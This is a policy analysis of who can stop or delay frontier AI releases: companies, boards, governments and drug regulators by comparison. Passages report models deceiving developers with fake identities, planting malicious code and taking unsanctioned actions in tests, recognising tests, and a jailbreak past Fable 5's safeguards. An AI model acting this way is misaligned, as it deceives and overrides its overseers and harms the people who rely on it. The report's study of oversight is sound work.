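OpenAI had an alternative in each of its cases. It could sell an existing model, launch a few weeks later or spend the resources on a product it now preferred. None of the decisions shows what the company would do if refusing to release a model meant losing a year's lead or a large part of its income.

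### Calls for outside verification

Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that people need a way to find out how companies make such decisions. An outside examiner with access to OpenAI's records could establish who cancelled the model and what score it would have needed to pass. The examiner could also check whether the verdict was right if they had access to the model.

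He was also concerned that, after a refusal, a company could train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault without removing the cause, so he wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. This concern applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks after the cancellation and which more often showed signs of recognising tests. Andrea Baronchelli's research indicates that testing AI agents one at a time cannot always predict how a group will behave, and companies increasingly use agents in groups.

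Outside testers found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, and OpenAI fixed it without anyone needing a veto. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with some of its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request in that test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix only strengthened a backup layer. SecureBio was assessing biological misuse, which did not include the faults that ended GPT-6.1 Astra.

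Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield doubted that voluntary decisions would achieve much, complaining that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He called for enforceable rules led by governments. GPT-6.2 Astra's quick arrival gives his complaint some support, although OpenAI did keep one faulty model from the public. Baronchelli compared that decision to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate it. The comparison also supports Newman-Griffis's call for government rules, because carmakers do not set the legal standard for brakes.

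Barez warned that companies might capture third-party evaluation of their models and turn regulation to their own benefit. He also wanted people to welcome decisions like OpenAI's rather than treat them as a setback to progress. A company that expects only bad headlines from admitting that a model failed has good reason to keep its launch dates secret and drop the model quietly. A confidential report to an independent examiner would reduce that incentive, provided the examiner could publish if the company misrepresented what happened.

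## What boards have done with their power over releases

As far as outsiders know, no board of a frontier AI company has cancelled a model. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt releases, has formally asked for at least two delays.

### The committee's two delays

In November 2025 Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said in an interview that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or change a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter. But he said that OpenAI's safety commitments could turn out to be "just the words on paper", and that nobody outside the company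 could yet tell whether they were.

Six months later, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Kolter described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain quoted this testimony in its September 2026 review but found no public information about when or why the committee had acted.

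TechYes (2026), which carried The Verge's coverage of the trial, reported that the committee had "formally delayed" models. Kolter's own word, "requested", is weaker, because a request takes effect only if the executives agree. If they agreed each time, the committee's power to delay a release over their objections has not been tested. The executives may have agreed because they accepted the committee's authority, or because it asked only for delays they did not much mind.

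Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so both requests probably fall in the 21 months before he testified. OpenAI's July 2025 postponement of its open-weight model could be one of them, but nobody has publicly linked the committee to that decision. The Astra decisions came after his testimony.

The informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's position than the formal ones. A question can delay a launch only if the company waits for the answer, and OpenAI seems to have waited. This suggests that in practice a model stayed unreleased until the committee had finished its review. Asking for data is also an easy way to slow a launch, since a director can do it without claiming that the model is dangerous.

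Kolter was a defence witness and had reason to make the committee sound effective, but he gave a specific number under oath, which OpenAI's minutes could confirm or contradict. The number of models the committee reviewed is missing, and two formal delays among ten reviews would suggest a much more demanding committee than two among fifty. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee examined both the launch criteria and the test results for o1, a reasoning model from September 2024, so its work goes back at least that far.

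### The committee and the Astra models

The committee's part in the largest safety decisions of 2026 is unknown. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the committee either approved GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, or chose not to stop it. Neither OpenAI's statement clearing the model nor its launch-day safety summary mentions the committee.

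An outside test published after the launch is some reason to ask what the committee saw. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model used fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate what it would do elsewhere. But OpenAI had described the model before launch as its most aligned to date, and a committee that relied only on the company's tests would have had a more reassuring picture.

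Nor has anyone publicly credited the committee with the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jackson called "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part.

By then Paul Christiano had joined the committee. OpenAI announced his appointment six days after it released GPT-6 Astra. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that by November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent and said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

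Few company directors have called for their industry to stop part of its main work. Christiano's views probably lie outside the range of the other directors' views, so he is less likely than most new members to be absorbed, in Tsebelis's sense. But the committee's voting rule is not public, and if it decides by majority, the other members can outvote him.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known use of board power at a frontier company was to remove a chief executive, not to block a release. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, has denied that they acted out of fear of a technical advance. She said they no longer believed what he told them.

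Toner's complaint was partly about releases. In an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she said the board did not hear in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." A board that learns of a launch this way has no chance to object, whatever its legal powers. Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the directors for years and sometimes lying to them, and said he always had an innocuous explanation. The directors also learned late or by accident about incidents involving the Deployment Safety Board. Altman has denied trying to deceive the directors.

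OpenAI's directors voted on 16 November 2023 to remove Sam Altman and chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to replace him as interim chief executive. They had the legal authority to do so, and no court or shareholder overruled them, but over the next few days they lost the cooperation of almost everyone they needed.

The directors made this worse by explaining very little. Their public statement said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and they were reluctant to say more. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives threatened at one meeting to quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Murati had told directors of her own doubts about Altman, and the board had chosen her to replace him. The directors had complained for years that they lacked information, and their reluctance to explain the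 dismissal lost them the support of people who might have agreed with them.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Not everyone who wanted Altman back can have thought the directors were wrong about him. In testimony quoted by Sarkari Forms, one witness at the 2026 trial recalled thinking that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating.

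Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, made the employees' threat to leave believable. It had no seat on the board and could not block the dismissal, but it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Employees could therefore leave and continue their work, and OpenAI could have lost most of its staff. Other investors also had no vote, but they had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Staff stood to lose the money from that sale if OpenAI collapsed. The four directors gave way, and only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board after Altman returned.

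Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley later concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their experience supports this, but it does not show that a board would lose a fight over a release. Dismissing a chief executive works only if someone takes over the job and the staff keep working for the new leader. Blocking a release requires less cooperation, because the company only has to hold the model back and can keep selling its existing products. The board can also settle for a delay or a narrower launch, and it can point to a failed test, which is easier to defend to employees than a loss of trust.

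Some of the OpenAI staff who defeated the board in 2023 might now support directors who held back a dangerous model. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on slowing AI development.

A board's power to refuse a release depends partly on its power to dismiss the chief executive, because dismissal would be its main sanction if he launched the model anyway. David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance who testified for Musk, said that a board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the organisation's mission, as Piedmont Exedra reported. At OpenAI, the staff's threat to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 made dismissal a less believable threat, and so made ignoring a refusal less risky. The promises that OpenAI made to two attorneys general in 2025 partly restore the deterrent, because a chief executive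 who defied the safety committee would now also have to deal with officials his staff do not work for and so cannot threaten to leave.

### Anthropic and the other companies

There is no public account of Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust stopping, delaying or narrowing a release. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented the decision as the company's own, and it is not publicly known whether either body played a part.

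Because the Trust has no vote on individual models, a trustee who opposed a launch would have to persuade the board or replace some of its members. Replacing directors takes longer than the days or weeks between a final review and a launch, and it could provoke a revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced. The Trust is better able to choose cautious directors long before a dispute than to stop a launch once the board disagrees.

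Anthropic's board presumably took part in at least one decision that affects releases, since the company needed the board's approval to drop its promise to pause. No board at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft or xAI is publicly known to have stopped a release.

### How bad news reaches a board

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 addressed their open letter of 8 October to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council. Each had helped produce the kind of evidence a release reviewer needs. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can still monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, Jasmine Wang co-led the work on safety cases, and Mikita Balesni worked on tests of alignment.

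Korbak and colleagues argued that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and need outside experts to work out what to do about them. They said OpenAI was still writing its rules for such contacts during the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. If staff could lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, those who remained would have to guess what was allowed, and people in that position tend to be cautious and say less. Balesni also said he had discussed his work on preserving monitoring with board members and senior executives. If so, OpenAI dismissed someone who was giving directors information that had not passed through several layers of management.

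The researchers denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the norms of the time. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside organisations and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Such evaluators could give the committee a second source of evidence, provided they reported to it directly.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI replied the next day that it had not dismissed the three for raising safety concerns and that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo.

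Both sides could be right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, and a committee that promises confidentiality needs employees who respect it. But even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who do not know exactly what the offence was. They could learn what they may share from the written rules that the researchers requested, but not from OpenAI's statement about its motives. The letter does not show that any warning has failed to reach the committee, and the committee's members are best placed to notice if employees have begun to bring them fewer warnings.

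Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed. That risk could still have kept former employees from telling outsiders, or a later board, what they had seen.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much can happen below board level. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its hacking tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. The break-in happened during testing,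 so even a perfect veto over launches would have come too late to prevent it.

### Whether boards refuse in private

The lack of public refusals could mean that boards do not refuse, or that they get what they want in private. There are good reasons to suspect that they do not refuse. OpenAI's two boards have nearly the same members, and two directors who joined both boards after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI and the press have attributed every publicly explained halt to the company or its staff.

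Kolter's testimony is the strongest evidence that boards act in private. Until May 2026, the public record showed no delays by OpenAI's committee, although it had asked for two and caused others with its questions. Because so few decisions become public, a lack of reported refusals is weak evidence that a board has never refused a release. If outsiders learn of one refusal in ten, a board that has refused three releases has a 73 per cent chance of appearing to have refused none. By Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, the committee's two known requests for delay also make it likely that OpenAI's staff prepare models with its objections in mind.

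For OpenAI, then, private influence better explains the silence, though the evidence covers only delays that executives accepted. No public case shows the committee prevailing over executives who were determined to launch. For Anthropic and the other companies, the silence is very weak evidence either way, because no director has had to answer the question at trial.

Secrecy may help a committee get its way. An executive can agree to a private delay without embarrassment, and a public refusal might tell attackers about a flaw before engineers have fixed it. Directors might also object only in emergencies if every objection became news. But secrecy also means that a committee that does nothing gets the same public credit as one that works hard. Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders can't see or verify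 a confidential delay.

Publishing the number of delays each year, and the reasons for them once any flaws are fixed, would keep most of the benefits of confidentiality. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers in the annual mission report that the 2025 agreements require. Kolter has already given the number of formal delays in open court, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that this number must stay secret.

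## When governments have delayed, narrowed or withdrawn a release

Governments have changed many more AI releases than boards are known to have, but these changes usually applied in one region and concerned the handling of personal data. In June 2026, the United States instead acted over hacking, a danger that company safety frameworks also cover. It made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their launch, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to offer a new model to a small group first.

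### Late arrivals in the EU and Britain

The fullest count of delayed and withheld releases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK.

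Those shares come to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI counts 68 instances in total, so it seems to count a model twice if it was late or missing in both markets. Between 11 and 18 per cent of the releases were therefore late or missing in at least one of them, depending on how many were counted twice.

Meta held back the largest share of its releases, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. The EU average across the four companies was 11 per cent.

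Few of the delays affected the most capable model at the time. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, although developers there could build on it as soon as Americans could. Delays have become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that the companies now have mature compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to chatbots.

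The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay, and they call the results tentative. They attributed 56 of the 68 delays mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The remaining three had no clear cause. Even if a quarter of the 56 were wrongly attributed, regulation would still be the main cause of 42 of the 68 delays, or 62 per cent.

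A consistent bias would matter more than scattered mistakes. Public explanations for delays often come from the companies, which would rather blame a regulator than admit that a product isn't ready. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, asked whether companies had strategic reasons for postponing AI features in the EU. One example was Apple, which blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, but was introducing its AI features gradually around the world anyway.

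Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained a model on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, but the act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study and were not yet enforceable.

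*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, said policymakers should weigh such delays when they design AI rules. He was treating a delay as a drawback, which is fair if the model was harmless. The dataset cannot show whether it was, because it records when a model arrived but not whether the regulator's worry was justified.

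### Bard and Meta's assistant

Google planned to launch Bard in the EU in the week of 12 June 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, said Google had told it about the launch only recently. The regulator had not received a detailed briefing or seen a data protection impact assessment, in which a company sets out a product's privacy risks. It asked for the assessment and sent Google more questions, and Google called off that week's launch.

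Google released Bard in the EU on 13 July, about a month late and almost four months after its first release in the US and UK. Google had added clearer notices and more control over personal data, and it agreed to report back to the regulator three months later. The delay was a late-stage reversal, since the launch had been days away, but it was unrelated to the safety objections of Google's own reviewers. The Irish regulator asked about personal data, so a chatbot that gave dangerous advice could still have satisfied it.

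In May 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would start training its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait. Meta agreed on 14 June and said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being, because the product would be second-rate without local data.

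The regulator had asked Meta to delay training on EU users' data, and Meta chose to delay the assistant as well. Nine months later, in March 2025, it launched a text-only version in the EU, using a model that it said was not trained on that data. It began the training only in May 2025, after Europe's data protection authorities had issued a joint opinion and Meta had made it easier for users to object. So Meta could apparently have offered some version of the assistant without the disputed data, and regulation explains only part of the wait.

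A delay in one region is much weaker evidence of a working veto than a halt everywhere. The company gives up less by complying because it keeps its other customers. A regional delay also protects against fewer harms. Keeping a chatbot out of Europe can protect Europeans from misuse of their conversations, but it does little to prevent hacking, because someone in another country can still use the model to attack a European hospital. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for the versions that process images excluded people and companies based in the EU, but anyone elsewhere could download the weights.

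GovAI also compares launch dates with each other, not with the companies' plans. Its count therefore includes a company that always planned to launch in the EU two months after the US, even though nobody reversed a decision. It would miss a model that a government delayed by two months everywhere.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The framework focuses on hacking ability and other national-security concerns, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). One clause rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing or preclearance.

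Some officials had wanted more. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In May, Trump had pulled an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an administration official later told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If that request came before 9 June, the launch went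 ahead despite a government objection.

The next objection was a compulsory order. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

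The letter did not explain the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it in a particular way. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company later tested its older and smaller models and some competitors' models, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit.

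That evidence suggests a false alarm, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation thought both the original and the improved safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the original ones justified a shutdown. The best defence of the government is that nobody can know on the first day how large a newly found hole in the safeguards is, so a short halt while engineers find out may be sensible even if the hole turns out to be small. But officials had set no public limit on acceptable risk, so outsiders have no agreed standard for judging the decision.

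The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter cited "significant progress" in talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on release protocols, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

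By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to its most capable models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. This matters for judging the veto because a better filter makes the model safer, while promised cooperation mainly gives the government more influence over the next model.

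### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will use a product. The department can do this in a private "is-informed" letter to one company.

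Lawyers doubted that either provision applied this broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet, without handing over the technology, was not an export. Congress was considering extending export controls to remote access, a bill that would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

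The government could reply that access is enough to steal a model's abilities. In a process called distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. The relevant rule does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. The article argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled export.

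An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have little reason to rule on the order.

Even if the order was lawful, it was an odd way to stop a dangerous model. It restricted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that verified citizenship could have kept selling the model to Americans, some of whom might also misuse it.

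The order was easy to issue, however. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that an is-informed letter does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. No other department could block the order, so one letter could remove a model from the market in an evening. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the bureau had acted on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

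### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. At the government's request, it first gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman wrote that this replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", so the government had narrowed a planned release. No law required OpenAI to agree. On 8 July, 12 days after the announcement, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

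OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm. But it had just seen the government's order to Anthropic, which had launched without the government's approval. Refusing might have led to a complete shutdown, so a short limited preview was less risky. In terms of veto bargaining, the order had made disagreement riskier for OpenAI, so a request alone could have the same effect as a veto.

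Critics from different political camps have called the result licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now decides which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement. The administration can point to the clause in its order that disclaims licensing. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". At the same hearing, he said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary route.

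An ordinary licensing system forbids release without approval, publishes its criteria and allows appeals. The American arrangement does none of these. A company may lawfully launch unless officials act to stop it, though a developer of a model with strong hacking ability would now be reckless to launch without asking. "Licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on a few companies, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it is. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds.

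The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

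Secrecy makes it harder to learn from a government veto. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were acting on safety concerns or punishing a company they disliked. A safety reviewer inside a company may also have mixed motives, but a government that can choose its targets in secret could favour one competitor over another. Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

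### What other rules allow

The EU now has the broadest formal power over frontier models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) later confirmed in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

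A launch does not need the European Commission's approval, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These statutory powers give the EU roughly what the Commerce Department achieved by letter, although only for the European market. There is no public sign that the Commission has used the recall power against a model.

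American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model by the time they launch it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but cannot block a model's release. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

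The federal government resisted even these laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says it opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it feared the effect on development. This opposition makes the sudden intervention against Anthropic more surprising, and suggests that American policy could change again just as quickly.

China comes closest to requiring permission for a release. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities, and in practice they wait for clearance. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after approval. Under official guidance from 2024, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers are acceptable. Most of the risks listed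 in the guidance concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and individual rights, so a model could pass the test even if it were very good at hacking.

India tried a similar default for two weeks. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still under test. Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister said the rule was meant for large platforms. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked companies to label such models instead. The episode shows that prior approval is hard to introduce suddenly, but it was too short to test how well approval would work.

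| Rule | What officials can do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Question a company and order it to stop using personal data | The product launches |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate a model, then restrict, withdraw or recall it; impose fines | The model launches |
| US order of June 2026, with export controls | Ask for early access; require a licence for foreign users | The model launches, though companies may wait for a signal |
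| California's SB 53 | Seek penalties for missing or false disclosures | The model launches |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Seek penalties, under rules similar to California's | The model launches |
| China's assessment and filing rules | Withhold clearance for a public service | The service waits |
| India's advisory of 1 March 2024 | Refuse permission | The model was supposed to wait; dropped after two weeks |

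Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger powers, but none of their bills is law. The Center for American Progress mentions the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Only an approval requirement like Schiff's would keep a model unreleased by default.

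### Which dangers lead governments to act

Most government interventions have not targeted the dangers that company gates are mainly meant to catch. GovAI traces the delays in Europe chiefly to personal data, and China's assessment focuses on what a chatbot may say. These concerns are legitimate, but a regulator that is good at catching privacy violations may be unable to recognise a model that can hack into a power grid.

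The two American cases are closer to the purpose of a safety gate because both involved hacking, but they are weak evidence that the government can identify the right models to stop. In one, officials withdrew a model over an exploit that much weaker models could reproduce. In the other, they have not publicly identified any fault in GPT-5.6 that was fixed during the 12-day wait. No government is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model because it could help make a biological weapon or because it deceived its users.

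OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users and exceeded its instructions. Government rules might not have stopped the release. Californian law would have required OpenAI to publish a report at launch, which might have revealed the problem without preventing the launch. The American framework focuses on hacking, so officials might not have objected. The European Commission could in principle have restricted the model under the AI Act, but only after learning of the problem and showing that it created a risk on a European scale. Customers would probably have been using the model by then.

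To learn of a fault in time, governments need early access to a model, which most cannot demand. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was not going to get new OpenAI and Anthropic models to test, according to reports relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute cannot legally require developers to show it a model before launch.

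A government can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, which no safety team or board at these companies has yet publicly shown it can do. Anthropic openly disagreed with the order of 12 June but obeyed it within hours.

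## How often final approval is refused in other industries

Frontier AI companies have refused too few finished models to calculate a meaningful rate, but drug regulators and competition authorities have made thousands of comparable decisions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned down half of new drugs on first application between 2000 and 2012. US merger agencies now act against fewer than one in a hundred of the deals reported to them.

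### New drugs

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company has to supply evidence that the drug is safe and works, which usually takes years of clinical trials. Only about one in six drugs that enter trials wins approval, so the drugs that reach final review have already passed a long selection.

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications for drugs with active ingredients new to the American market. The FDA approved 151 of them on first review. Companies resubmitted 87 of the others and won approval for 71, bringing the total to 222, or 73.5 per cent. Half of those 71 drugs waited more than 435 days after the first refusal, and one waited six and a half years. The remaining 80 had not won approval by June 2013, when the count ended, though the most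 recent applicants had had little time to try again.

The FDA can refuse a drug when it is unsure, without having to prove harm. In many of the refusals, the company's evidence did not settle whether the drug was safe and effective. In 24 cases the right dose was uncertain, and in 20 the trials had measured something that did not reflect a meaningful benefit to patients. Another 20 drugs beat a placebo but seemed to work less well than existing treatments. In 11 cases, more patients died on the new drug than on the treatment it was compared with, and the FDA approved none of those 11 during the study.

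The 50 per cent refusal rate is too high to use as a benchmark for AI safety reviews, which do not usually assess whether the product works. Sacks and colleagues found a safety deficiency in 37 of the 71 drugs that later won approval and in 43 of the 80 that did not. Together these drugs account for 26 per cent of all applications, which is a closer benchmark. The similar shares in the two groups suggest that companies could often answer a safety objection with more data or a different dose. Weak evidence of benefit was harder to fix, as it affected 39 per cent of the drugs that later won approval and 76 per cent of those that did not.

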